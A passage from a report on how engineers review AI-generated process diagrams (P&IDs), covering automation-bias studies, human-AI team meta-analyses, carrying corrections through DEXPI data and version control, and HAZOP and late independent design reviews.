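The detection rates so far come from people checking other people's work. A machine-made diagram could be harder to check because it looks finished, or easier because the reviewer is suspicious of it. Researchers could find out by planting the same errors in P&IDs drawn by engineers and P&IDs drafted by a language model, then comparing how many a reviewer finds in each. A limited search found no such trial. In the closest studies, professionals rated or corrected machine-made diagrams and specifications, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

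### Nine architects rank car diagrams

In *Automated Generation of SysML Activity Diagrams from Industrial Requirements Using LLMs*, Franze, Fuchß and colleagues, several of whom work at the carmaker Porsche, started from 727 real requirements for vehicle functions. They used language models to turn the requirements into activity diagrams, which show the steps a system carries out and what passes between them. System-level diagrams show how a car's main systems work together, and subsystem-level diagrams show what happens inside each of those systems. Subsystem-level diagrams are closer to P&IDs in detail.

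Nine architects, who design cars' electronic systems, compared the results for three use cases (things the car has to be able to do). For each use case and level, they saw three diagrams without knowing where they came from. Experts had drawn one, and the models had generated the other two, one from scratch and one when they could choose from a library that included the parts the experts had used. The table gives the average ranks, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

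| Diagram | System level, case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Subsystem level, case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated from scratch | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| Generated with the library | 1.33 | 2.29 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.86 | 2.17 |
| Drawn by experts | 2.50 | 1.29 | 2.17 | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1.50 |

In their summary, Franze and colleagues say the architects rated generated diagrams above the experts' at system level. This was true in cases 1 and 3, but in case 2, which was more complex, the architects ranked the experts' diagram well ahead. At subsystem level the experts' diagram came first every time. That is a bad sign for P&IDs, although the models (GPT-4o and o1) are old and newer ones would probably do better. The averages imply that only six or seven architects ranked each set of three diagrams. In case 3, the gap between average ranks of 2.00 and 2.17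 amounts to one place in one architect's ranking.

The architects could rank a diagram first and still think it was inadequate. They also scored, from −2 to +2, how far they agreed that each diagram met all the requirements. In case 1, they considered all three diagrams inadequate on average. The favourite, with an average rank of 1.33, scored −0.83, and the experts' own diagram scored −1.17.

The system-level diagram generated from scratch for case 3 had an F1 score of 0.00 against the experts' diagram, meaning that practically nothing in the two matched, yet the architects ranked it slightly higher. Perhaps the model found a different design that was just as good, or perhaps the architects missed what was wrong with it. The survey doesn't show which, because nobody planted errors or listed which requirements each diagram failed to meet.

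The architects also disagreed a good deal, and 14 of the 18 diagrams were somebody's first choice. If P&ID reviewers vary this much, one engineer's good opinion of a draft is weak evidence that it is sound. A specific finding, such as "nothing protects the steam side of E-101", is more useful because a colleague can check it.

### The specification that looked too good

In *The Perfection Paradox*, a study at Google, Ahmad, Macvean and colleagues (2026) asked 16 experts to judge three specifications for the API of an imaginary social media platform for children. An API is the set of rules by which one program requests data or actions from another. A version of GPT-4o trained on Google's design rules had written one specification, and professional engineers had written the other two. The experts rated each specification on 11 qualities without knowing which was which, and had to justify each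 rating in at least 25 words.

The AI's specification scored highest on ten of the 11 qualities. Its lead was largest on meeting the requirements, where it averaged 3.19 out of 5, compared with 2.00 and 2.31 for the others. Even so, it gave parents no way to block types of content or limit which accounts their child could follow. The brief included parental monitoring but didn't list these functions. Much as with the missing relief valve on E-101, someone who checked the specification against the brief would find nothing missing.

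Some experts did see deeper problems. One objected that the design handled "likes" and comments the same way, although a large system needs stricter guarantees for comments. Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 experts noticed each problem, so the study gives no detection rate.

Experts rated the AI's work highly but found its consistency unsettling, which is the paradox in the paper's title. One called it "almost mechanical". Ahmad and colleagues argue that this polish creates an "illusion of correctness". The AI's specification had very few small visible faults, such as inconsistent names. A badly thought-out specification written by a person usually has these faults too, and they prompt reviewers to look harder.

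This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A test would put the same design flaw into a tidy specification and an untidy one, then compare how many reviewers find it in each. The tidy specification may also have been better in substance, since the experts thought it met more of the requirements.

Only three of the 16 experts correctly picked out the AI's specification, a result compatible with guessing. Ahmad and colleagues describe it as significantly worse than chance, but if all 16 had chosen at random from the three specifications, three or fewer would have been right about one time in six. A company should therefore label machine-made diagrams rather than expect reviewers to recognise them by how they look.

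### Reviewers who had something to compare against

In *Spec2Control*, ABB engineers used GPT-5 to generate control diagrams for 65 plant sections and counted the errors by comparing them with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed. The model got 98.6% of the main control connections and 168 of 173 alarm settings right. In one diagram, it wrongly fed a valve's signal back to a controller.

Scripts compared the diagrams with reference diagrams, and people then went through the mismatches. The figures therefore measure how many errors the diagrams contained, not how many an engineer would find without a reference diagram. The comparison left out the "glue logic", the timers and yes-or-no conditions that link the main blocks, because there are many valid ways to build it. The team considers this part especially hard to check, so the scores omit the part where a reviewer needs most help.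 Engineers had also reviewed the input texts before the model received them. On a real project, vague or contradictory texts would probably cause more errors.

The team estimates that the tool saves 94–96% of human labour, assuming that drawing a section by hand takes 86 to 128 minutes and fixing a generated one takes five. The estimate leaves out the 43-minute content check because both kinds of diagram need it. Including the check for both lowers the saving to 63–72%, and checking then makes up about 90% of the remaining work. A manager who budgets for a 95% saving would therefore cut most of the time needed for review.

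In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (2026), the architect Stephen Gallagher describes giving 13 models his sketches of a simple house and a drawing set from an older project, and asking each for a full set of construction drawings. He judged the best set, from Claude Opus 5.5, good enough to obtain a building permit. No model released before September 2026 had drawn the floor plans without significant errors in the basic layout.

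Opus 5.5's first draft had mistakes at the edges of the roof. It reached its final result after Gallagher sent written comments and two rounds of redlines (corrections marked on the drawings). He says the flaws resembled those of a talented but inexperienced person and that the model responded to redlines as a person would. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven because the weakest models got no feedback.

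His account is good evidence that review can improve a machine-made drawing, but weaker evidence about what review misses, because he describes the corrections without counting them and judged the final result himself. He had also drawn the sketches, so he already knew what the house should look like. An engineer who checks a P&ID against somebody else's brief knows less about what the drawing should show.

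### Why a finished draft invites trust

A polished appearance probably contributes to over-trust. On a P&ID, a set pressure with no basis looks the same as a calculated one. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write parts of a systems engineering document and compared them with an expert's version. When the models were carefully prompted, text-similarity software couldn't tell their writing from the expert's. When the researchers read the models' writing closely, they found requirements fixed too early, numbers with no basis and needless detail.

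A finished draft can also anchor its reader, who starts from the answer already there and adjusts it too little. An engineer who draws E-101 from scratch has to decide what protects each side of it, but one who reviews a finished drawing can accept the arrangement without considering that question. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student makes a similar point about AI-made designs, saying "you don't actually see the issues" because the tool has already done the work. This is one remark from a focus group, but it describes how a reviewer can miss a problem because nothing prompted them to suspect one.

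The volume of diagrams makes this worse. GPT-5 took about an hour for each of the ten texts in *Spec2Control*, or roughly ten hours for all 65 plant sections. An engineer would need about 46 hours to check them, at 43 minutes a section. The backlog grows fastest where checking is hardest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer to a machine more often when its output is harder to verify. A reviewer of P&IDs might check the tags carefully but accept the relief valve sizes without checking them, although the sizes matter more.

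How much of the backlog engineers read properly then depends on how much time they have. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32% of faulty drafts when it could look up one item, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but an engineer with time to check only a third of the values on a sheet is limited in much the same way.

Readers are also less careful when a tool has a good record. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for making diagrams and set it to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. The researchers had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage use more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference.

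Judging a draft by the errors you notice is sensible as long as they are a fair sample of all its errors. On a P&ID project they won't be, because automatic checks remove the misspelt tags and mismatched line sizes before the engineer opens the file. The engineer may then trust the draft more, although a missing relief valve or a wrong failure position is as likely as before. The checks are still worth running, but a lack of obvious errors doesn't justify a faster review.

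### Experiments with wrong advice

The best recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which researchers in Pakistan recruited doctors between June and August 2025 and randomly divided them into two groups. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group got suggestions without errors, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions.

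About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the model, but neither fully protected them. Since both groups had access to AI, the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, shows how much experience helps. Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms and saw a suggested rating they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

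| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so looking only at those cases would hide the benefit of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists did about twice as well as the others, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Part of each drop in accuracy comes from losing a correct suggestion, so the table overstates the harm caused by the wrong suggestions themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study that avoids this problem by including a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of its 223 healthcare professionals below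 that baseline.

These participants had a case to solve and received advice on it. An engineer reviewing a generated P&ID is told to look for mistakes, which should make them more alert. In *EduPanel* (2026), which is closer to that situation, experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points off to 41% at three points and 55% at four.

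A rate of 44% is a little below the roughly half of errors that people find in spreadsheets and software written by others, so over-trust may do little extra harm when the reviewer's whole job is to find errors. However, ratings of teaching videos have little in common with P&IDs, and nobody in that study checked human ratings for comparison.

People resisted wrong advice much better in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Participants made an identification, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Cadets at West Point, the US military academy, switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. The cadets' training may explain their lower rate. Both rates may be low because participants had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

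The West Point researchers note that they measured only one kind of over-trust, following wrong advice. They did not test whether people overlook something because the machine never mentioned it, which is the greater worry with a missing relief valve. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* reports an experiment that compared showing clinicians every AI prediction with withholding the uncertain ones. Withholding them reduced the harm from over-trust overall, but the clinicians missed more real cases. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Engineers could make the same mistake with a checking tool that hides its less certain warnings.

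### What engineers say they do

Engineers generally say they don't take AI output on trust. *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company Omni Calculator surveyed 403 engineers and engineering students in the United States in January and February 2026. Of the 347 who used AI, 88.8% trusted its results only with verification, 5.8% trusted them without hesitation, and 5.5% didn't trust them at all.

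To verify results, about 52% of the survey's respondents do a quick calculation by hand, 29% look in a manual or textbook, and 14% trust a result if the reasoning and steps look correct, a test that fluent language model output passes easily. A quick calculation would show that the 50 mm solvent line is too small, but it would not show that E-101 needs another relief valve, because the draft contains no number for the missing valve that an engineer could recalculate.

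The survey answers are self-reported, and some came from students. Respondents used AI mostly for coding and calculations, so they may not have been thinking of drawings. But even if every answer is honest, the survey doesn't contradict the experiments. An engineer can verify every value that looks doubtful and still miss most of the errors, because few values in a good draft look doubtful. Doctors also learn to question a diagnosis, but that did not fully protect the doctors in the 2025 trial.

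### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They express each difference as g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A g of 0.5 is a moderate difference. Their similar analysis from 2024 mostly covered older kinds of AI.

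| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI clearly helps people on average, but a company deciding whether a review is worth its cost needs to know what the person adds to the AI. The second row covers experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In these, the person and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. If the AI is more accurate than its reviewer, some of the reviewer's corrections will replace right answers with wrong ones.

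Results depend heavily on whether the person or the AI is stronger at the task. In the 2024 data summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a person and an AI working together beat the better of the two alone by 0.46 where the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. The newer analysis supports only part of this. In it, people with AI did far better than people alone where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. It therefore gives less reason to think a skilled engineer gains much from an AI that is worse at the job.

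Dividing the work, for example by having the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, was associated with better results on both measures. This supports leaving tags and line sizes to programs so that the engineer can concentrate on failure positions and relief cases.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect, and that results varied widely between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers did small spot checks. Average scores are also a poor guide to rare errors in P&IDs. A review that made ordinary details slightly worse would still be worthwhile if it caught one missing relief valve.

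### How a company can strengthen the review

Over-trust makes a review less effective, but the review is still useful. Experts who find 44% of errors would remove about nine out of 20, and Gallagher's redlines turned a flawed first draft into a usable set of drawings. In *Controlling Context* (2025), chip designers who used AI were not very worried about its accuracy. Verification already takes more than half of the development effort in their field and regularly catches errors, whether a person or a machine made them. This is somewhat reassuring for process engineers, but less so than for chip designers, because a chip team can simulate a design against its specification many times before manufacture, while much of a P&ID's safety depends on people thinking of the right hazards.

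Asking reviewers the right question seems to help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing and then decided whether the resulting draft was ready. Before deciding, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to predict what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

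The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the task feel more demanding. Adding the question about changed steps brought no further benefit and may have done harm. Yet participants thought that question was more helpful, so a company shouldn't choose its review method by asking reviewers which they prefer. The result comes from writing tasks and may not carry over to drawings, but the method takes little effort to try. A reviewer of the solvent plant could list the draft's assumptions about E-101. One would be that only steam ever enters the steam side, which is false if a tube bursts.

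Reviewers can also form a view before they see the draft, though the evidence that this helps is indirect. The cadets had answered first, and the experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings after comparing them with the AI's. An engineer could list the hazards and protections from the brief and the PFD before opening the generated P&ID, then compare the drawing with the list, as Gallagher did with his sketches. Making the list takes much less time than drawing the sheet.

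Explanations from the AI are a less certain remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't reliably reduce over-trust and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Both findings can be true, because an explanation that makes people more willing to agree with the AI raises their average score when the AI is usually right. A P&ID reviewer is looking for the cases where the AI is wrong, so a source the reviewer can look up for each value is safer than a persuasive explanation.

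*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes a more formal approach, used to check data for the European train control system. An engineer other than the designer already has to review every rule, and the developers extend this requirement to anything a language model writes. For each kind of item, a table lists the reviewer, the reference to check it against and the fault that requires rejection. For PSV-101, the reference could be the data sheet for E-101, and the reviewer would have to reject any set pressure above 50 bar. This gives reviewers a specific check to make instead of a general duty to look over the drawing. The developers have not yet reported how many errors their reviewers catch this way.

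Companies could also plant a few errors in generated P&IDs, tell reviewers to expect some, and record how many they find. This would give a company its own detection rate, including for omissions. It might also keep reviewers alert, since people in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues relied less on a tool after seeing it fail. Someone would have to list the planted errors and confirm that all of them have been removed before the drawing goes to the next stage.

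## Correcting a diagram by hand and carrying the change through

Suppose a reviewer finds that the draft connects PSV-101 to the steam side of E-101 instead of the solvent side. On a paper diagram, the reviewer can correct the connection with a red pen. A generated diagram stores the connection in both the picture and the data file behind it, and other documents depend on it too. If the engineer corrects only the picture, the data file and those documents will still have PSV-101 on the steam side.

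### The picture and the connection

DEXPI files store a drawn line separately from the connection it represents. AVEVA's *Element Definitions* describes a CenterLine element, which holds the line's shape on the page. Another element, Connection, records the items at the two ends. An engineer can therefore move a line to tidy a crowded sheet without changing what it connects. But if the engineer drags the end of the line to a different nozzle, the drawing program must also update the Connection element, or the file will still record the old connection.

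Some programs can carry a hand correction through to the data behind the diagram. ABB's *Topology machine* describes "smart" P&IDs, which come with a database of the items on the sheet. Marking up a PDF doesn't change any underlying data. Visio can record which shapes a line joins, but another program has to read that information and carry the change through.

### What returns from Visio

In the copilot built by Gowaikar and colleagues, the engineer checks the elements and connections in Visio and adjusts the drawing. The copilot then extracts "the position and shape information" and inserts it into the existing DEXPI file. The paper doesn't mention a corrected connection, a changed value or a new valve returning to the file. The group may have built this and not described it. If the copilot works only as written, corrections in Visio would have these results:

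| Correction in Visio | Picture | DEXPI file afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move P-101 to make room | Correct | Correct |
| Move the PSV-101 line to the solvent side | Correct | Line drawn to the solvent side, connection still to the steam side |
| Change the set pressure from 55 to 50 bar | Correct | Still 55 bar |
| Add a relief valve on the steam side | Correct | No valve, or a symbol with no equipment behind it |

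So the only correction that safely gets back to the DEXPI file is the one that doesn't affect the engineering. If an engineer corrects a wrong connection only in the drawing, the model would still build on the error if the next prompt includes the plain-language description, which comes from the DEXPI file. The error will also reappear if someone later redraws the sheet from the data, and the engineer who fixed it has no reason to look there again.

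Ordinary back-checking would not catch this, because the new print and the marked-up one both show PSV-101 on the solvent side. Gowaikar and colleagues' tests would also miss it. They scored only the DEXPI file because fixed rules produce the drawing from it, but that is no longer true once somebody edits the drawing. In Zhu and colleagues' gas-storage file, the feed stream starts and ends at the same port, and correcting the drawing would hide that fault too.

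A company can test in an afternoon whether its software keeps corrections when a diagram is exported. Someone reconnects one line, changes one pressure and adds one valve in the drawing, then exports the file and opens it in a different program to see which of the three corrections are still there.

### Correcting the data instead

Correcting the entry for one wrong nozzle and letting fixed programs redraw the rest is safer than asking the model to generate the diagram again. Schweidtmann notes that two runs of the same brief give different designs, so a new run could change parts of the sheet that the engineer has already checked.

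The engineer could make the correction in an ordinary design tool instead of editing the XML by hand, since CADMATIC's P&ID program both imports and exports DEXPI, according to the company's *The DEXPI XML format*. *SAGE* (2026) describes another approach, for software diagrams. The user types a request, and a language model identifies the component it refers to. A program turns the request into an explicit edit to the diagram's data, then validates the result before accepting it. The tool keeps a record of each step, so the user can go back to an earlier one.

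Even methods that start from the data can leave out the last step. The rule-based program from Schulze Balhorn and colleagues corrects a graph of the P&ID, but their paper doesn't cover converting the corrected graph back to DEXPI.

In Schweidtmann's platform, ChemE-as-Code, people and agents write the P&IDs, the equipment and line lists, and the design basis. Programs generate the PFD, the simulation results, the 3D model and the cost estimate from those files, and nobody should edit the generated files by hand. An engineer who finds a wrong temperature on the PFD therefore has to correct the flowsheet data and regenerate the PFD. If someone edits a generated sheet anyway, the platform's checks report it.

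Regenerating a file after a correction helps a reviewer only if it introduces no unrelated changes. Schweidtmann tested six of the generators with fixed software versions, and each produced identical files when given the same input. On another operating system, two kinds of file differed, but only in their line endings. So when the engineer corrects one entry and regenerates the drawing, any other difference should follow from that correction.

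### Two sound edits, one inconsistent design

Git, the version-control system that the platform uses, merges changes as text without interpreting the equipment they describe. In Schweidtmann's example, one revision renames pump P-301A to P-303A in the equipment list, while a parallel revision adds a line to P-301A on the P&ID. Each revision is consistent by itself, and Git merges them without a warning because they don't change the same text. The merged P&ID has a line to P-301A, which is no longer on the equipment list.

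Each reviewer approved a revision that was correct at the time, so neither made a mistake. The platform's check finds this conflict because it looks up every tag on the P&ID in the equipment list, but it has to run on the merged files, not only on the two revisions separately.

Some conflicts leave every tag intact. Suppose one engineer raises the delivery pressure of P-101 from 40 to 48 bar, which is still below the 50 bar limit of E-101. Another engineer, working from the old pressure, replaces E-101 with a cheaper exchanger that withstands 45 bar and resets PSV-101 to match. After the merge, the pump can exceed the exchanger's pressure limit, and PSV-101 may open in normal operation. A check that compares only tags would miss this, so someone has to read the merged design or write a rule that compares the pressures.

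### How far one change spreads

Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that someone who replaces a pump may have to update five kinds of document, from the P&ID to the control logic. Schweidtmann used the ammonia plant his agents had designed to test how many of the affected files the checks point to. He made five changes, each on a separate copy, and ran the checks once after each change without repairing anything. He counted a file as reached if a finding flagged it or named it.

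| Change | Files expected to be affected | Reached | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump renamed | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Line enlarged from 200 to 250 mm | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Pump head raised by 25% | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Feed gas composition changed | 115 | 4 | 3% |
| Plant capacity raised by 20% | 161 | 5 | 3% |

Renaming had the best results because a program can easily detect that a tag no longer exists. Even so, the checks did not cover some files, including the cable schedule and the cost estimate.

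The more powerful pump keeps its tag, so every reference to it still works. The checks did not cover the electrical list, which would matter if the pump needs a larger motor. They also did not cover the data sheet of the spare pump, P-301B. If nobody updates that sheet, the company could buy a spare that can't replace the main pump. A missed update like this is more dangerous than a wrong name, and the checks were less useful for catching it.

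The two lowest results are low partly because the checks stop at the first layer that fails. Both changes upset the mass balances, so the first pass ended before it reached most of the later documents. Once the balances were fixed, a second pass would reach more files. The 3% is a fair measure of what an engineer sees at first, but it understates what the checks could find over several rounds.

A separate agent session wrote the lists of expected files before the tests, and no engineer has reviewed them. The share of files reached is too low if a list includes files that didn't need attention, and too high if it omits files that did. The ranking is more believable than the percentages because the reasons for it are fairly clear.

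### A larger plant with the same pipes

Schweidtmann then asked one agent to raise the capacity from 1,500 to 1,800 tonnes a day and carry the change as far as it could. This took 49 minutes and cost USD 8.55. The agent simulated the plant again and updated control settings, data sheets, relief loads and costs. It changed 128 of the 161 expected files, or 80%. The checks then reported no errors and 252 warnings, down from 268 warnings on the original design.

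But the agent left every P&ID, line size and vessel dimension unchanged. With 20% more flow through the same pipe, the fluid moves about 20% faster. In the 80 mm solvent line to E-101, the speed would rise from about 1.7 to 2.0 metres a second, which is still normal. In the ammonia plant, however, 36 lines exceeded their design velocity, 20 of them by more than 10%. The checks missed all 36 because no rule compares a line's flow with its size.

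The cost estimate looked reasonable too. Equipment costs rose by 12%, which is believable for a 20% larger plant because bigger equipment usually costs less per tonne of product. The estimated cost of making ammonia fell from 688 to 674 euros a tonne, partly because the estimate still priced the vessels and columns at their old sizes.

The agent reported all this itself. It calculated the velocities, listed the equipment that would need resizing and said it would not trust its own costs. A reviewer could have learned that the work was incomplete from the agent's report, but not from the check results alone. This was a single run, and another might get further. The instructions described the budget as tight, although the agent used less than half of it.

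A list of changes would not have made the problem obvious, since the most important files were among the 33 that hadn't changed. A reviewer would need a list, written beforehand, of the files that should change, and would then need to open any on it that hadn't.

### Values that people copy

The data sheet for furnace H-101 lists a heat duty of 68,616 kW, while the flowsheet lists 69,829 kW. The platform reports a calculated value as out of date when its recorded inputs change, but it missed this conflict because it has no record that the duty on the data sheet came from the flowsheet. The cost basis also uses the old figure of 68,616 kW, so an engineer who compared only the data sheet with the cost basis would find that they agree.

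Schweidtmann and Demeyer recommend defining each value once and linking every other use to it, so that nobody has to copy it. But if a supplier has already quoted for a furnace of 68,616 kW, I think the figure on the furnace's data sheet shouldn't change without anyone noticing. For the links it records, the platform sensibly marks the dependent value as out of date and leaves it unchanged until someone recalculates it.

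### Carrying one correction through

These results support correcting the data first and then regenerating the drawing from it. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has measured whether teams that work this way leave fewer errors than teams that mark up drawings. The main advocates also have a stake in this approach. Schweidtmann built the platform, and Demeyer founded a company that develops such software commercially.

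For the missing relief valve on the steam side of E-101, the work might go as follows:

1. The engineer marks the valve on the drawing, as usual, and lists the documents it should affect. These include the P&ID, the valve and line lists, the relief calculation, the layout and the cost estimate.
2. Someone adds the valve to the data as PSV-102, with its connection to the steam side, its set pressure and the line that takes its discharge to a safe place.
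3. A program regenerates the drawing, and the engineer compares it with the marked-up print.
4. The engineer reads the list of changes. It should contain the valve, its piping and little else, and somebody has to explain anything unexpected.
5. The engineer opens every document on the first list that has not changed and decides whether it should have.
6. The checks run again after the correction has been merged with everyone else's work.

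Engineers don't need to learn Git to see the changes. Schweidtmann and Demeyer suggest highlighting them on the P&ID, which would resemble the redlines engineers already read.

Keeping each revision small also helps. *LOGIC* (Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three small language models could pick out the changes an engineer had requested from a list of all the changes in an aircraft wiring revision. Their F1 scores fell from between 0.89 and 1.00 with four changes on the list to between 0.44 and 0.62 with 64. Larger models would probably do better, and the study didn't test engineers, but a reviewer looking for one relief valve among 64 unrelated edits has a similar problem.

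A simple program that matched distinctive names and identifiers scored 1.00 at every length when the request contained them, but zero when the request described a part only by its connections. A comment such as "connect PSV-101 to the solvent side of E-101" is therefore easier to trace through a revision than "move the relief valve by the heater".

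## Hazard studies, independent verification and approval

Once the engineer's corrections are in the files, the P&ID goes to the HAZOP team. The earlier checks mostly compare the drawing with the design. The HAZOP team examines what the plant would do if something went wrong, so it has a better chance of noticing that necessary equipment is missing from the drawing.

### One deviation on the steam side

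The team divides the plant into sections called nodes. In each node, it combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with conditions such as flow, pressure and temperature. "More pressure" is one such deviation. The team looks for causes, works out what would happen if nothing intervened, and then lists the safeguards on the P&ID. For the steam side of E-101, the entry might be:

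| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A tube bursts and solvent at 40 bar enters the steam side |
| Consequence | Pressure passes the 12 bar limit, and the exchanger could split and release hot solvent |
| Safeguards | None (PSV-101 is on the solvent side and opens at 50 bar) |
| Recommendation | Calculate the flow from a burst tube, then add a relief valve or specify a stronger exchanger |

In a hazard study, the team starts from a cause and looks for the item on the diagram that deals with it. If that item is missing, the safeguards column stays empty, so nobody has to spot the gap by looking at the drawing.

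But somebody in the room has to think of a burst tube, because the prompt "more pressure" doesn't specify one. Even then, the team could wrongly dismiss it. The Chemical Engineer's *Seven Deadly Sins* describes how easily people do this with the "double jeopardy" rule in API 521, an industry standard on pressure relief. Under that rule, designers need not provide for two unrelated causes of overpressure at the same time. The rule doesn't exclude a burst tube, which is a single cause because the pump delivers 40 bar in normal running.

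HAZOP can also miss hazards. Among the limitations Elhosary (2024) lists from earlier work, a HAZOP considers single events rather than combinations and can overlook hazards that match no guide word. Clarke (2022) adds in *The Hazards of Transient Operations* that hazard analyses often concentrate on steady running. Start-up was by far the most common trigger among the changes of operating state that Clarke examined. An operator starting the solvent plant might open the steam before the solvent valves and heat trapped liquid. A team that considers E-101 only in normal flow may never discuss this.

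### Errors the team inherits

Suppose the label on E-101 gives a limit of 50 bar for both sides because the model copied the solvent-side value, while the true steam-side limit is still 12 bar. The team considers the burst tube and compares 40 bar with the 50 bar on the label. Its reasoning is sound, but the wrong limit leads it to conclude that the steam side can withstand the pressure.

This is arguably worse than not discussing the case, because the worksheet now lists tube rupture as considered and safe, which gives a later reviewer less reason to open the exchanger's data sheet. A HAZOP is good at finding missing protection when the drawing is accurate, but it is a poor check of that accuracy. Someone should therefore compare the pressures, temperatures and failure positions with their sources before the team meets.

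The drawing can also change after the meeting. On the ChemE-as-Code platform, the HAZOP file records which revision of each sheet the study used. Schweidtmann reports that the platform marks the study as needing review if somebody later edits the sheet. A company that keeps its HAZOP as a separate report has to compare the revisions by hand.

### What late reviews find on projects designed by people

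Some owners pay for another review after the ordinary checks, usually by engineers from outside the project. Flower, a process manager at ABB, summarises 22 of these reviews over five years. They covered new plants, major modifications and existing plants. The reviewers looked at relief systems, emergency shutdown and the HAZOPs, and recorded 1,552 findings, about 71 per project.

They gave code 1 to the most serious findings, where the design was demonstrably unsafe or had a major flaw, or a significant document was missing. Projects were supposed to correct these before going further. There were 371, about 17 per project. Flower gives this as 25% of the findings, although 371 is 24% of 1,552.

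The most severe findings came from relief and blowdown (relief valves and emergency depressurising) and layers of protection (the study of whether each hazard has enough separate safeguards). Flower reports that 53% of findings were data omissions. The article does not make clear whether this share and the 25% apply to all the findings or only to those in these two areas. ABB's conference paper on the method gives none of these figures.

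A data omission here usually means missing evidence, such as a relief valve with no supporting calculation. The valve may be the right size, but nobody can tell without the calculation. The 371 findings are therefore not a count of dangerous faults, but they do show that documents with serious gaps had reached a late stage of design despite any earlier checks. The findings also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows what the ABB reviewers missed. ABB sells this kind of review, so figures from another source would be useful.

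Martin and Flower point out in their conference paper, *A Method for Project Safety Design Verification Across a Global Organisation*, that a reviewer can redo a calculation but not a HAZOP, because a HAZOP depends so much on the discussion in the room. The reviewer can judge only the method and the record. Poor HAZOPs were a problem on the ABB projects, and Flower blames contractors who used their own standards instead of the client's. Flower recommends auditing the design before the HAZOP begins, which would also help with inherited errors.

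Martin and Flower include an example report on a relief study. The reviewers checked a tenth of the calculations in detail and found them all correct, but they also recorded a significant flaw. The designers had not considered that draining a storage tank at full speed could create a vacuum inside it. Checking every calculation would not have revealed this, because there was no calculation for that case. To prevent such omissions, Martin and Flower propose a grid with causes, such as a blocked outlet, down one side and conditions, such as an external fire or a failed utility, across the top, and the designer has to consider every combination.

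Some gaps in protection remain after a plant starts operating. *Common "Design Flaws" Identified during Pressure Relief System Analysis* (2016) describes flaws that engineers often find in working refineries and petrochemical plants. Some are simple mistakes, and others come from not considering the whole system.

### Design errors behind accidents

*Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012) covers 284 accidents involving pipes, reactors, tanks and other main equipment. It reports at least one design error in 224 of them (79%) and 526 errors in total. Poor layout was the most common kind (17%), and inadequate protection, which includes the type and size of relief devices, made up 14%. About a third of the errors began in basic engineering, when engineers develop the P&ID and hold the HAZOP.

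The 79% figure depends on a broad definition of design error. Kidam and Hurme counted one whenever the accident report recommended changing the process or its operating procedures. A recommendation to add a second valve would therefore count even if the original design met every standard of its day. About 41% of the changes were to items such as alarm settings and manuals rather than hardware.

Better review would not necessarily have prevented 79% of the accidents. Most accidents have several causes, and in earlier work the same researchers found that design made up about a quarter of all contributing factors. The records also don't show whether reviewers overlooked an error, saw it and accepted it, or never had a document that showed it.

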